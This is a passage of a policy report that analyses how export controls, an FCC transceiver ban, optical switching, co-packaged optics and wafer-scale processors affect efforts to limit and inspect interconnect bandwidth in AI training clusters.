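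A more basic difficulty is that training can run on old networking equipment. Llama 3.1 405B needed an average of about 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) per GPU for its gradients, and Ethernet has had a 10 Gb/s standard since 2002. Rubin, a faster GPU, would need about 15 GB/s (120 Gb/s) per GPU under the same settings, which the 200 Gb/s adapters used in ordinary cloud servers could carry. With DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, a 128-GPU copy of Llama could exchange its updates through a single 10 Gb/s port.

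Denying a developer the fastest network parts would therefore mainly affect traffic that has to cross servers quickly, such as that between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It could not enforce a strict limit between pods, because researchers' proposed caps range from 1 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s, and even the cheapest office switch can handle more than that. Enforcing such a low limit would require controlling how the operator uses the equipment, through inspections or locked settings.

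Ordinary data centres use the same Ethernet switches and transceivers as AI clusters. Operators of AI clusters are usually the first to buy each new speed, so a rule that restricted only the fastest generation would spare most other customers at first. The threshold would need regular updates as ordinary data centres adopted faster equipment. A buyer could also use two slower ports in place of one fast one.

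### How US export rules classify the equipment

The US Commerce Control List places most switches, adapters and optical components in entry 5A991, for telecommunications equipment. The entry covers practically every data-centre switch, because one of its thresholds is a total data rate of only 90 Mb/s. But it mainly restricts exports to countries under anti-terrorism controls, and sales to civilian buyers in China generally don't need a licence. Equipment with built-in encryption may fall under separate entries, which usually allow commercial sales too.

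An older entry, 4A003.g, comes close to an interconnect limit. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s one way, and exporters need a licence to ship such equipment to China. A 400 Gb/s port runs at 25 times that threshold. However, the entry excludes passive parts and network controllers, and a general-purpose Ethernet switch is hard to describe as specially designed for this purpose. DeepSeek's 400 Gb/s InfiniBand network suggests that the entry has not kept fast cluster networks out of China.

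The rules on AI processors hardly affect switches, because switches do little arithmetic. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch can add up gradients as they pass through it, and NVIDIA rates it at 14.4 trillion operations per second for this task. At 16 bits, that is a TPP of about 230, about a twentieth of the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.

Some rules restrict networking parts because of the buyer or the use. Exporters need a licence to sell almost any American product to companies on the US Entity List, such as Huawei. Chinese military buyers face extra restrictions on telecommunications equipment. The rule on Chinese supercomputers covers processors and various other chips and electronic components, if the exporter knows they are for such a machine. It defines a supercomputer as a machine that can perform 100 petaflops (100 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within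 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s reach the 32-bit figure, but a developer could stay outside the definition by spreading the same GPUs over a larger space.

None of these rules restricts switches, adapters or transceivers in general on the grounds that they will go into an AI cluster. The US could write such a rule without a new legal framework, since 4A003.g already includes the concept of equipment that aggregates computers. The hard part would be wording the rule to cover cluster networks without also covering every cloud company's purchases.

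### The planned ban on Chinese transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to ban imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers because it feared Beijing could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centres. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was working on the ban but had not published it.

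The FCC must authorise most electronic devices that emit radio energy, even unintentionally, before companies can import or sell them. It refuses authorisation to equipment on its Covered List, which lists products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the FCC can add equipment to this list only after a decision by another body, such as a panel of security agencies. Since December 2025 the list has included whole categories of foreign-made products, such as drones and consumer routers. Devices already authorised have generally been exempt.

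A ban's reach would depend on how it defined "Chinese". According to Wallstreetcn, Innolight and other leading suppliers have expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and their plants outside China can already meet American demand. A ban on modules made in China might therefore change little, while a ban on Chinese companies would also remove those plants' output. Arnold & Porter instead expect a ban like the recent entries, covering all foreign-made transceivers, including American designs assembled abroad. Manufacturers with a plan to move production to the United States could probably apply for exemptions.

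Researchers at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the FCC that a transceiver is one of several components with their own logic, which an attacker could exploit without the user's knowledge. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) accepts this argument for components with logic in general, although much of the research it cites concerns processors, modems and firmware. Because a transceiver carries all of a link's traffic, it is a plausible place for an attack, and also for a regulator's meter or speed limit. A data centre's owner would have similar reasons to distrust a meter or limit that a foreign government had installed.

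Objections came quickly. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, reported that industry officials were worried about the scope of a ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, reported Counterpoint's argument that American cloud companies would bear much of the cost. TrendForce warned of longer delivery times, and of a wider shortage if China responded by restricting indium phosphide.

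Microsoft and other companies met White House officials about the supply problems. In AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council says that a ban could nearly halt data-centre construction. Many companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. Miller was lobbying against the ban, so he had reason to stress the worst case, but a serious delay is plausible because the table lists half a million modules for one cluster. The American suppliers Coherent and Lumentum are too small to replace the Chinese ones.

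Supporters of a ban include the House of Representatives' committee on China, which objects to Innolight in particular. According to Electronics360, the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and the company disputes the designation. The list restricts purchases by government contractors, as Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* explains, but it doesn't stop other companies from buying Innolight's modules.

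A separate FCC order, adopted on 22 July, denies authorisation to a device with logic-bearing parts from a company on the Covered List if the FCC would have refused the same device from that company. The FCC declined to extend this to all suppliers under a foreign adversary's control. A transceiver from a listed company could fall under the order, but Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the list. Some September headlines, including *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), suggested that the danger to Chinese suppliers had passed, but they concerned only this order. It took effect on 13 October, and the FCC soon blocked two products that contained parts from Huawei's chip subsidiary, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

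The import ban was still under discussion in the latest report, from 11 November, and the FCC had not commented on it publicly. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were considering banning only transceivers of 3.2 Tb/s or more. That would give American manufacturers time to expand, because Morgan Stanley expects production of these transceivers to increase in 2028 and data centres to install them widely in 2029. In September, lawmakers from both parties introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems.

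The 3.2 Tb/s version would set a link-speed threshold, but it would not limit how fast American clusters could communicate, because operators could buy fast modules from other suppliers or use two Chinese 1.6 Tb/s modules. The episode suggests that transceivers would give a future government leverage if it wanted to restrict clusters. It also suggests that both countries have leverage, since the United States could withhold switch chips and signal processors from China, and China could withhold modules and indium phosphide from the United States.

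### Optical circuit switches

Google has published the most detailed descriptions of optical circuit switches in AI clusters, mainly in two papers from 2023, *Lightwave Fabrics* and *TPU v4*. In its Palomar switch, two tiny movable mirrors reflect a beam in turn, directing it from one fibre into another. Voltages tilt the mirrors, and cameras help keep them aligned. Changing a connection takes milliseconds, which is far too slow for directing packets one by one, so the operator sets the mirrors for a job and normally leaves them in place while it runs.

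A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Copper cables join the 64 chips in each rack into a 4×4×4 cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links to other racks, for a total of 96. Links from matching positions on opposite faces go to the same optical circuit switch, so the pod needs 48 switches, each of which receives two links from every rack. Google can tilt mirrors in these switches to join all 64 racks into one machine or divide them into many separate ones. A cluster of 98,304 of these chips would have 24 pods and 1,152 switches, plus a separate network to connect the pods.

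An inspector could use the mirror settings to see how the pod's racks are connected. When every link is in use, each switch joins its 128 links into 64 pairs, so a list of 3,072 pairs covers all 48 switches. If a rule allowed groups of at most 512 chips, the inspector could check that no chain of connections joined more than eight racks. The check would have to include indirect connections because TPUs can pass data along for one another.

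This map reveals nothing about the model or its users, so it should raise fewer objections than a tap. The switches work at any data rate, and Google has kept using them as its links became faster, so an inspector's equipment would not need replacing with each generation of chips, unlike a tap that has to keep up with every packet. The switch passes no usable signal between two racks unless a mirror path joins them. The switches could also make it easier to repair a fixed set, because the operator could replace a broken rack with a spare and the settings would record the replacement.

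The same simplicity limits what an inspector can learn, because an optical circuit switch can't count packets or distinguish training from inference. It also can't slow a link to 1 Mb/s, since a connected beam carries whatever rate the equipment at each end supports. It could completely separate groups from each other, but another device would have to provide the small amount of bandwidth that inference needs.

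Google's own software sets the switches' mirrors, so a set-up that looks compliant during an inspection could change in milliseconds. An inspector would need a continuous record from a source that the operator couldn't alter, perhaps the alignment cameras. Even that record would cover only the fibres connected to the switches. Patel and Nishball report that Google's optically switched fabric stopped at 8,960 chips and that Google used its ordinary data-centre network for larger training runs. Two groups of chips that appear separate in the switch record could therefore exchange gradients over the data-centre network.

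In Jupiter, Google's general data-centre network, optical circuit switches join large blocks of ordinary packet switches. A block can relay traffic between two others that have no direct link, so the mirror settings show which blocks could communicate but not which ones do. Because every machine in such a network can usually reach every other, an inspector would learn very little from these settings about the size of a training run.

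### Would optical or analog clusters use the same equipment?

Most photonic and analog processors built so far produce digital results, so clusters of them could use the same adapters, switches and transceivers as GPU clusters. If the processors trained models faster than GPUs, their clusters would need more of this equipment. Export entries such as 5A991 and 4A003.g would apply to the equipment just as they do when it connects GPUs.

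This would change if processors exchanged light directly, without converting their results to digital numbers. They would then need no adapters, packet switches or conventional transceivers, so controls on those parts wouldn't affect them. An optical circuit switch might still be useful, because it doesn't depend on the signal's format. But *Lightwave Fabrics* reports that light typically loses up to 2 decibels in the switch, about 37% of its power. A digital link can easily tolerate this loss because the receiver only has to distinguish a few signal levels. An analog link would represent numbers by the light's brightness, so the receiver would have to correct for the loss on every path, and noise would build up with each device the light passed through. Long-distance links between such processors would therefore probably stay digital, while direct optical links would be more practical over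 short distances inside a machine, where a regulator has less access.

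## Where does the chip end and the link begin when optics move into the package?

A plug-in transceiver is convenient for regulators because it sits outside the chip, where an inspector can count it, replace it or put a meter beside it. Manufacturers are now moving the transceiver's function into the package of the switch or processor, which is called co-packaged optics. This saves power, but it makes it harder to define where the chip ends and the link begins, as any rule on interconnect bandwidth must.

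### Why the optics are moving inward

Electrical signals fade as they travel along copper, and they fade faster at higher data rates. The loss compounds with distance, so if one metre of cable lets through a tenth of a signal's power, two metres let through a hundredth. According to Lightmatter (2026), which sells optical alternatives, copper's short reach limits today's scale-up networks to one or two racks.

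An electrical signal can lose most of its power even between a switch chip and a transceiver on the front of the same box. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at up to 22 decibels for a 200 Gb/s channel, so as little as 0.6% of the power arrives. The transceiver therefore needs a signal-processing chip to repair the data before converting it to light. Placing the converter, or optical engine, right beside the switch chip reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives and the repair chip is unnecessary.

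NVIDIA says each port of its Spectrum-X switches uses 25 watts with plug-in transceivers and 5 watts with co-packaged optics. At its stated port speed of 1.6 Tb/s, that is 15.6 and 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. The company's older figures are 30 and 9 watts, so the reduction in power may be closer to threefold than fivefold.

These numbers help explain why NVIDIA still uses copper for the links inside a rack. A Rubin GPU can send 14.4 Tb/s over NVLink, which would take nine of these ports. With plug-in optics at both ends, the conversion would use about 450 watts per GPU, almost a third of the 1,400 watts a Blackwell Ultra GPU uses. With co-packaged optics, it would use about 90 watts.

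Space is another constraint. Doubling the length of a chip's sides quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, where most fast signals leave. A 102.4 Tb/s switch has 512 channels of 200 Gb/s, and each normally needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive, or 2,048 wires in all. NVIDIA attaches fibres to the surface of its optical engines, so it can add ports without enlarging the package. A fibre can also carry several colours of light at once. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* describes a demonstration with eight colours at 32 Gb/s each, or 256 Gb/s through one fibre. The data must still cross the chip's edge to reach the optical engine, but designers can pack short wires inside a package more tightly than long ones on a circuit board.

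### From plug-in modules to the processor's own package

Plug-in transceivers, the first of three stages, are still widely used, and manufacturers are still improving them. DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026) describes XPO, a denser type that Arista introduced in 2026. XPO uses the existing suppliers and is easier to repair than co-packaged optics, but it doesn't remove the electrical loss. DIGITIMES suggested in July that XPO could reach mass production in 2027, before co-packaged optics.

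Co-packaged optics on switches, the second stage, are now used in working clusters. NVIDIA's Quantum-X Q3450 has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, or 115.2 Tb/s in total. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec using 144-port NVIDIA switches with co-packaged optics. The companies call this the first large-scale deployment to run production work (Rojas, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, 2026).

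NVIDIA also makes Ethernet versions with 102.4 and 409.6 Tb/s, and announced in May that they had entered full production. The phrase may suggest larger numbers than customers had received. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that in July TrendForce described the shipments as going to selected partners.

Broadcom (2025) likewise announced that it was "now shipping" Davisson, a co-packaged version of its Tomahawk 6 switch chip, but according to the same announcement, early customers were receiving samples. Davisson moves 102.4 Tb/s through 16 optical engines. Broadcom's older Bailly switch, with half that capacity, was in limited shipment in mid-2026. 许's fuller account of TrendForce's analysis, *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*, lists three bottlenecks: few suppliers can make optical engines in volume, new silicon photonics factories take a long time to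 build, and AI chips compete for the same advanced packaging.

The third stage, which is still in development, puts optics on the processor's package. In September 2025 the start-up Ayar Labs and the chip designer Alchip presented a design with more than 100 Tb/s of bandwidth per accelerator (insideHPC's *Alchip and Ayar Labs Unveil Co-Packaged Optics for AI Datacenter* (2025)). That is about 3.5 times the bandwidth of Rubin's NVLink if the figure covers both directions, and 7 times if it covers only one.

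Ayar Labs describes its optical engine as production-ready in *AI Scale‑Up Beyond the Rack*, but the company was still moving towards high-volume manufacturing in September 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs expands 2026 funding to $650m*. On 4 December, Ayar Labs and MediaTek announced that they had finished designing a further set of engines and sent the designs for manufacture. Customers have yet to evaluate the first chips.

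Lightmatter showed a prototype tray in October 2026 with four accelerators that share 102.4 Tb/s of optical bandwidth, or 25.6 Tb/s each. That is slightly less than the 28.8 Tb/s a Rubin gets over copper, if both figures count the two directions together. The advantage of the optical links here is that they can carry data farther than copper.

NVIDIA has a research prototype that places optical engines on the interposer, the piece of silicon that connects the dies in a package. The company has not announced a product date. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) describes the work as preparation for systems after 2028. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* reports that co-packaged optics will first appear with NVIDIA's Feynman GPUs in 2028.

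| Where the optics are | Product | Bandwidth | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in module | 800 Gb/s transceivers | 0.8 Tb/s each way | In wide use |
| Switch package | NVIDIA Quantum-X Q3450 | 115.2 Tb/s | In use (November 2026) |
| Switch package | NVIDIA Spectrum-X Photonics | 102.4 or 409.6 Tb/s | Shipping to selected partners (July 2026) |
| Switch package | Broadcom Bailly | 51.2 Tb/s | Limited shipments (July 2026) |
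| Switch package | Broadcom Davisson | 102.4 Tb/s | Samples (October 2025) |
| Processor package | Ayar Labs and Alchip design | Over 100 Tb/s per accelerator | Announced (September 2025) |
| Processor package | Lightmatter tray | 25.6 Tb/s per accelerator | Prototype (October 2026) |

### Applying the January 2026 definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined interconnect bandwidth in January 2026 for companies applying to export certain AI chips to China. The definition adds up the two-way transfer rate over "all of the IC's inputs and outputs" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip), but excludes "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package". The scope of this exemption is clear for plug-in transceivers but unclear for an optical chiplet, a small separate die that sits beside the processor and converts its signals to light.

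Suppose a processor has 3,200 GB/s of optical bandwidth, counting both directions, which is what Lightmatter's prototype would provide for each accelerator if its figure is also two-way. The processor reaches its fibres through an optical chiplet in the same package, and it has an ordinary 128 GB/s electrical connection to the host computer. There are at least three ways to read the definition:

| Reading | What counts | Total |
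|---|---|---|
| The IC is the processor die, and all its links to other dies in the package are exempt | The host connection | 128 GB/s |
| The exemption covers only data whose destination is inside the package | The host connection and the processor's optical traffic | 3,328 GB/s |
| The IC is the whole package | Everything that enters or leaves the package | 3,328 GB/s |

The second and third readings would differ if the chiplet could also relay data from one fibre to another without passing it through the processor. If the wires between the processor and the chiplet carried only 1,600 GB/s, the second reading would give 1,728 GB/s, while the third would still give 3,328 GB/s.

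The wording somewhat supports the first reading, because the same notes treat memory dies inside the package as separate ICs. The optical chiplet would then also be an IC, with the fibres as its outputs. But the chiplet does no AI arithmetic, so an application to export the processor might leave out the chiplet's bandwidth.

The likely purpose of the exemption supports the other readings. It seems meant to exclude internal wiring, such as the link between the two dies of a Blackwell Ultra, and a fibre to another rack isn't internal wiring. The independent laboratory that tests each shipment could also more easily measure what leaves the finished package than what passes between dies inside it.

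Strangely, the first reading also exempts an optical engine only when it sits inside the package but off the processor die. If the manufacturer put the engine on the circuit board just outside the package, the wires leading to it would count, and if the manufacturer built the optics into the die, the fibres would count as the die's own outputs. Ayar Labs and MediaTek are designing engines for use both inside the package and just outside it, so a manufacturer could change the declared figure 26-fold by moving the engine a short distance.

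The rule requires all traffic to working memory to count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, which partly closes this gap and could reverse the result. Accelerators on a scale-up network can often read one another's memory, so under the first reading of the rule, all 3,200 GB/s might count toward the memory total, which must stay below 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review.

A processor with the 4,800 GB/s of local memory bandwidth that NVIDIA's H200 has would then reach 8,000 GB/s and lose its eligibility. Under the other two readings its memory total would stay at 4,800 GB/s and it would pass. The reading that looks most lenient could therefore be the strictest. (If officials counted only one direction of the optical traffic, the total would be 6,400 GB/s, just under the limit.)

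Official guidance could settle the question. Otherwise, a government that wanted to use the definition as an interconnect limit should probably rewrite it to count all data that can cross the package boundary, whether by wire or by light. The 2022 definition had no exemption for chips in the same package, so it would have counted the wires to the optical chiplet, but also links that stay entirely inside the package. Counting only what crosses the boundary avoids that problem, though it gives manufacturers a reason to build larger packages.

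### What an inspector can still find

Co-packaged switches remove most of a cluster's transceivers, but not all. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* lists 216 switches for a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, as expected for a two-tier network. With plug-in optics, such a network needs four transceivers per GPU, three in switches and one at the GPU's network adapter. Co-packaging removes only the three in the switches. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a Quantum-X switch connects to GPU racks that still use plug-in modules.

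| Parts for 10,368 GPUs | Plug-in optics | Co-packaged switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 216 | 216 |
| Transceivers | 41,472 | 10,368 |
| Separate laser modules | None | 3,888 |
| Fibre links | 20,736 | 20,736 |

Lambda's claim that co-packaged optics remove transceivers "entirely" applies only to the switches. The company says a data centre with 128,000 GPUs would otherwise need about 655,000 transceivers. That matches a three-tier network of 131,072 GPUs with five transceivers per GPU, which excludes a sixth at each GPU's network adapter. The adapter transceivers would also disappear if the adapter or the processor had optics in its own package.

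Operators have good reasons to adopt co-packaged optics, whatever a regulator prefers. According to Lambda, they cut each switch's power from 7 kilowatts to 3.95. Across 216 switches, that would save enough power for 470 more GPUs, or 4.5% of the cluster. Co-packaged optics also leave fewer parts that can fail.

When optics move into the package, an inspector mainly loses the ability to substitute a different part. A regulator could in principle supply separate transceivers that count data or run slowly, and check that the operator had installed them. Nobody can do this with an optical engine sealed into a package, so the inspector would have to trust the switch's own counters or insert a separate device into the fibre. For a rack of 72 GPUs with one 800 Gb/s link each, that device would need 144 optical ports, two for each link.

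The fibres remain visible. The Q3450 has a separate fibre connector for each of its 144 ports, which an inspector could label and trace. Broadcom's Davisson follows the usual Ethernet standards and works with ordinary transceivers at the other end, so a meter or tap could read its signals without special equipment. On Lightmatter's tray, the optical connections engage automatically as the tray slides into the rack, so an inspector might have to remove the tray to examine them.

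An inspector can count fibres to learn which machines can communicate, but not how fast, because a fibre carrying eight colours of light looks the same from outside as a fibre carrying one. Even the 256 Gb/s in NVIDIA's demonstration is 256,000 times the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for a whole pod. At that rate, one overlooked fibre could carry the 8.12 GB compressed update from their example in a quarter of a second. An inspector enforcing a strict cap would therefore need to account for every fibre that leaves a pod.

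Lasers are a newer possible point of control. Both NVIDIA and Broadcom keep them outside the switch package so that technicians can replace them. Each Q3450 has 18 removable laser modules that supply eight ports each, so an inspector could disable ports in groups of eight by removing modules and sealing the empty slots. Registering 3,888 lasers would also be easier than registering 41,472 transceivers. Photonics Online names Coherent, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric as NVIDIA's laser suppliers. But an external laser provides only steady light, and the optical engine adds the data later, so an inspector would learn nothing about the traffic from a meter on the laser. Dimming the laser would make the link fail rather than slow it to a chosen speed.

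If the fibres lead to a packet switch, the switch can still count the data and limit the rate, even when the processors have optics in their own packages. If the fibres ran directly from one processor to another, or through an optical circuit switch, which doesn't read the data, the only counters would be inside the processors' packages.

Moving optics into the package also concentrates production. TSMC makes the photonic chips for NVIDIA's switches, SPIL packages them and Foxconn assembles the finished systems. The separate assembly of transceivers, in which Chinese companies lead, would matter less. A government with influence over these few companies could ask them to build a meter or limiter into the package, where it would be much harder for an operator to remove than a plug-in module. A rival government would have to trust that the manufacturer had built it honestly.

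Optical links could also enlarge the group of accelerators with the fastest connections. As long as NVLink runs only on copper, it stays within a rack, so the rack is a natural boundary for a regulator to use when defining a pod. NVIDIA plans to join eight racks with optical links, first with 576 GPUs and later with 1,152. Even if they were no faster than Rubin GPUs, 1,152 GPUs running at 35% of their rated 8-bit performance could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, over 40% of Grok 4's estimated training compute, without sending any gradients outside the group.

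The larger version may take longer than planned. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report that circuit board problems have delayed the new rack this version depends on. NVIDIA describes the 576-GPU system as having two layers of NVLink connections, with both copper and optical links. If the optical links run only between switches, the GPUs won't need optics in their own packages, and the switches will remain places to measure traffic.

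### Light passed straight between processors

In all these products, the fibre carries digital data, and electronics at each end convert it. The boundary would be harder to define if one photonic processor sent its results to another as light, without converting them. The fibre between the two packages would still be an output of one and an input of the other, so the January 2026 definition would seem to cover it. But the definition uses a transfer rate in gigabytes per second, and a beam whose brightness represents a value carries no fixed number of bits.

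A rule could assign a fixed number of bits to each value sent as an analog optical signal. The 2022 export rule treated analog operations as if they used 8-bit numbers, and the same convention would count a beam carrying 10 billion values per second as 10 GB/s. The true information content could be higher or lower, depending on how precisely the receiver can measure the light.

Other controls would be harder to adapt. Ordinary encryption works on digital data, so a scheme that limits a cluster by controlling its encryption keys could not protect an analog beam directly. An inspector could divert some of the light to a tap, but this would dim the beam and change the numbers it represented unless the receiver corrected for the loss. Deliberately dimming the beam would make the values less precise without reducing how many are sent per second. A regulator might have to either allow such a link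 at full speed or forbid it.

None of the photonic processors described earlier is known to work this way at scale. Both Envise and the processor from Meyer and colleagues use ordinary digital ports. Microsoft's optical computer and the all-optical chips announced in 2025 avoid conversion only within a single device. Smaller laboratory demonstrations of direct links may exist.

Equipment for routing light without converting it to electrical signals is more advanced. Google already uses optical circuit switches in its clusters, though for digital signals. On-chip versions are at an earlier stage. PsiQuantum's laboratory prototype has eight ports, while Google's mirror-based switches have 136 (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

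## How does a per-chip rule apply to a processor the size of a wafer or a rack?

Co-packaged optics make it harder to say where a chip ends, but a more basic problem for a per-chip rule is that companies keep selling larger units. Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. NVIDIA and Huawei join dozens or hundreds of processors into one machine. The larger the unit, the more traffic stays inside it, and the more training it can do without outside links.

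### A processor made from a whole wafer

Chip factories print many dies on a round wafer and then cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) explains that the factory adds connections between neighbouring dies, so 46,225 square millimetres of silicon work as one processor. That is 57 times the area of an H100's die. Every wafer has some flaws, so the design includes spare circuits and routes data around the faulty ones.

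The latest version, the WSE-3 Turbo, came out in August 2026. It has 900,000 small processing cores and is essentially the 2024 WSE-3 running twice as fast. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists 53.5 petabytes per second (53,500 TB/s) of bandwidth between the cores, but only 300 GB/s between the wafer and everything outside it.

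The wafer holds 44 GB of memory, less than a sixth as much as a Rubin GPU. Ordinary training with AdamW takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so a wafer alone could train a model of fewer than 4 billion parameters. For larger models, Cerebras's training clusters keep the parameters in separate memory servers and send them to the wafer one layer at a time. The gradients travel back the same way, and if several wafers share the work, other servers add up their gradients on the way.

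In a 2024 demonstration, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories used this method to start training a trillion-parameter model on a single wafer. The largest model fully trained on these wafers is probably Jais 2, an Arabic-language model with 70 billion parameters.

TSMC, which manufactures Cerebras's wafers, is developing a different method called system-on-wafer. TSMC cuts the dies apart, tests them, mounts the good ones side by side on a wafer-sized base and joins them with fine wiring. The base can hold stacks of the memory that GPUs use, which would remove the main weakness of Cerebras's design. In April 2025 TSMC said the most advanced version of system-on-wafer would have 40 times the computing power of its existing packages, and that it planned volume production for 2027.

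### Racks and supernodes

In NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, every GPU is linked to all nine switch trays, so data can pass between any two GPUs through a single switch. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 28.8 TB/s per tray, which adds up to about 260 TB/s for the rack. NVIDIA now lists 216 TB/s for the rack, plus 32.4 TB/s for the network adapters that connect it to other racks.

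Huawei calls its equivalent a supernode. US export controls limit its access to the most advanced chip factories, so it makes up for slower processors by joining more of them. Each Ascend 910C in its CloudMatrix 384 runs at about 0.78 petaflops at 16 bits, a fifth of a Rubin's speed. Together, the 384 chips reach about 300 petaflops, slightly more than NVIDIA's rack, which reaches 288. But NVIDIA's rack is more than four times as fast as Huawei's system when it trains in an 8-bit format of a type that Huawei added only in its later Ascend 950.

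This approach takes far more equipment. The 384 processors and their switches fill 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Fourteen of the 18 optical modules per processor serve the links inside the supernode, which are too long for copper. SemiAnalysis estimated that the system used almost four times as much power as the NVIDIA rack on sale at the time.

In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger successor, the Atlas 950, planned for late 2026. It would join 8,192 processors in 160 cabinets, with about 16,000 TB/s of internal bandwidth, and Huawei presents it as one logical machine. Meta used twice as many processors to train Llama 3.1 405B.

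### What a 600 GB/s limit would catch

The table compares bandwidth inside each unit with bandwidth leaving it. Both directions are counted, as in the 2022 export rule. The Rubin figure leaves out the link to the host processor. The wafer figures assume that Cerebras quotes bandwidth in one direction, as is usual for Ethernet. The last column applies only the rule's link condition of 600 GB/s per chip, not its separate condition on processing speed.

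| Unit | Inside | Leaving | Ratio | At or above 600 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | About 10 TB/s between dies (Blackwell Ultra's figure) | 3.45 TB/s | 3 | Yes |
| NVIDIA rack (72 GPUs) | 216 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 7 | Yes, each GPU |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 269 TB/s | 38 TB/s | 7 | Yes, each processor |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 26,800 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 89,000 | No |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 53,500 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 89,000 | Exactly at the limit |

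The ratios for the wafers are misleading because Cerebras adds up the links between all neighbouring cores, and data crossing the wafer takes up bandwidth on hundreds of them. A fairer measure is how much data can cross a line through the middle. Each core's share of the total is about 59 GB/s. If each core divides that equally among four neighbours, and about 950 cores lie along the line, the two halves of a WSE-3 Turbo can exchange roughly 14 to 28 TB/s. Half the GPUs in NVIDIA's rack can exchange 108 TB/s with the other half. The wafer is still more self-contained, since even 14 TB/s is over 20 times the bandwidth leaving the wafer, while 108 TB/s is about three times the bandwidth leaving the rack.

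A link limit would not have covered the most powerful single chip on the market, the Cerebras WSE-3, because its external links ran at half the limit. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the chip, but this assumes that most of the numbers are zeros, which the wafer can skip. TechPowerUp, reposting the company's 2024 announcement, says skipping zeros gives a speed-up of up to eightfold, so the speed on ordinary data is probably about 16 petaflops. At 16 bits, that is a TPP of about 250,000, or 50 times the A100's.

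The WSE-3 Turbo is twice as fast again. It would also be exempt if Cerebras's bandwidth figure already counts both directions. If the figure counts only one, Cerebras could make the processor exempt by disabling a single port.

For GPUs, the same limit would be much stricter now than it was for the H800, because NVIDIA would have to cut a Rubin's total bandwidth by more than four fifths. NVIDIA could choose which links to slow. The adapters that connect a Rubin to other racks use only 0.45 TB/s, so NVIDIA could keep them at full speed and reduce NVLink to just under 0.15 TB/s. This would hurt inference and tensor parallelism inside the rack, but it wouldn't slow the links that carry gradients between racks. A regulator who wanted to stop large training runs but allow inference would want to slow the links between racks and keep NVLink fast.

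### Choosing what to count

One remedy is to measure performance over everything the manufacturer has joined together. CSET explains that US rules already require exporters to calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, but only up to and including a circuit board. The WSE-3, for example, consists of 84 dies, each with a TPP of about 3,000. Judged separately, the dies would have fallen into the 2023 rule's second tier, which required only notification, but together they have 52 times the TPP needed for the strictest controls.

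A per-chip rule seems to work for wafers. Cerebras reports that it needed licences, which impose strict security conditions, to send its systems to two customers in the United Arab Emirates. But a rack contains many circuit boards. NVIDIA puts two Rubins on each board, so the rack's processors count as 36 separate items with a TPP of 280,000 each, although the whole rack has a TPP of about 10 million. This hardly matters for an export ban, because each board is far above the threshold, but it would matter for a rule that allowed small groups of chips and not large ones.

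Performance density, which the US added in 2023 to catch groups of smaller chips, is a poor guide to the power of a wafer. The WSE-3's density is about 5.4, lower than the A100's 6.0 and less than a third of the H100's. This is partly because, according to CSET, exporters must count the whole area of the logic dies, including built-in memory, but not separate memory stacks. Cerebras builds all of its memory into the wafer, which lowers the density, while a GPU's main memory doesn't count. The WSE-3 Turbo runs the same silicon twice as fast, which raises its density to 10.8. Both wafers exceed the threshold on total TPP, so they are controlled whatever their density.

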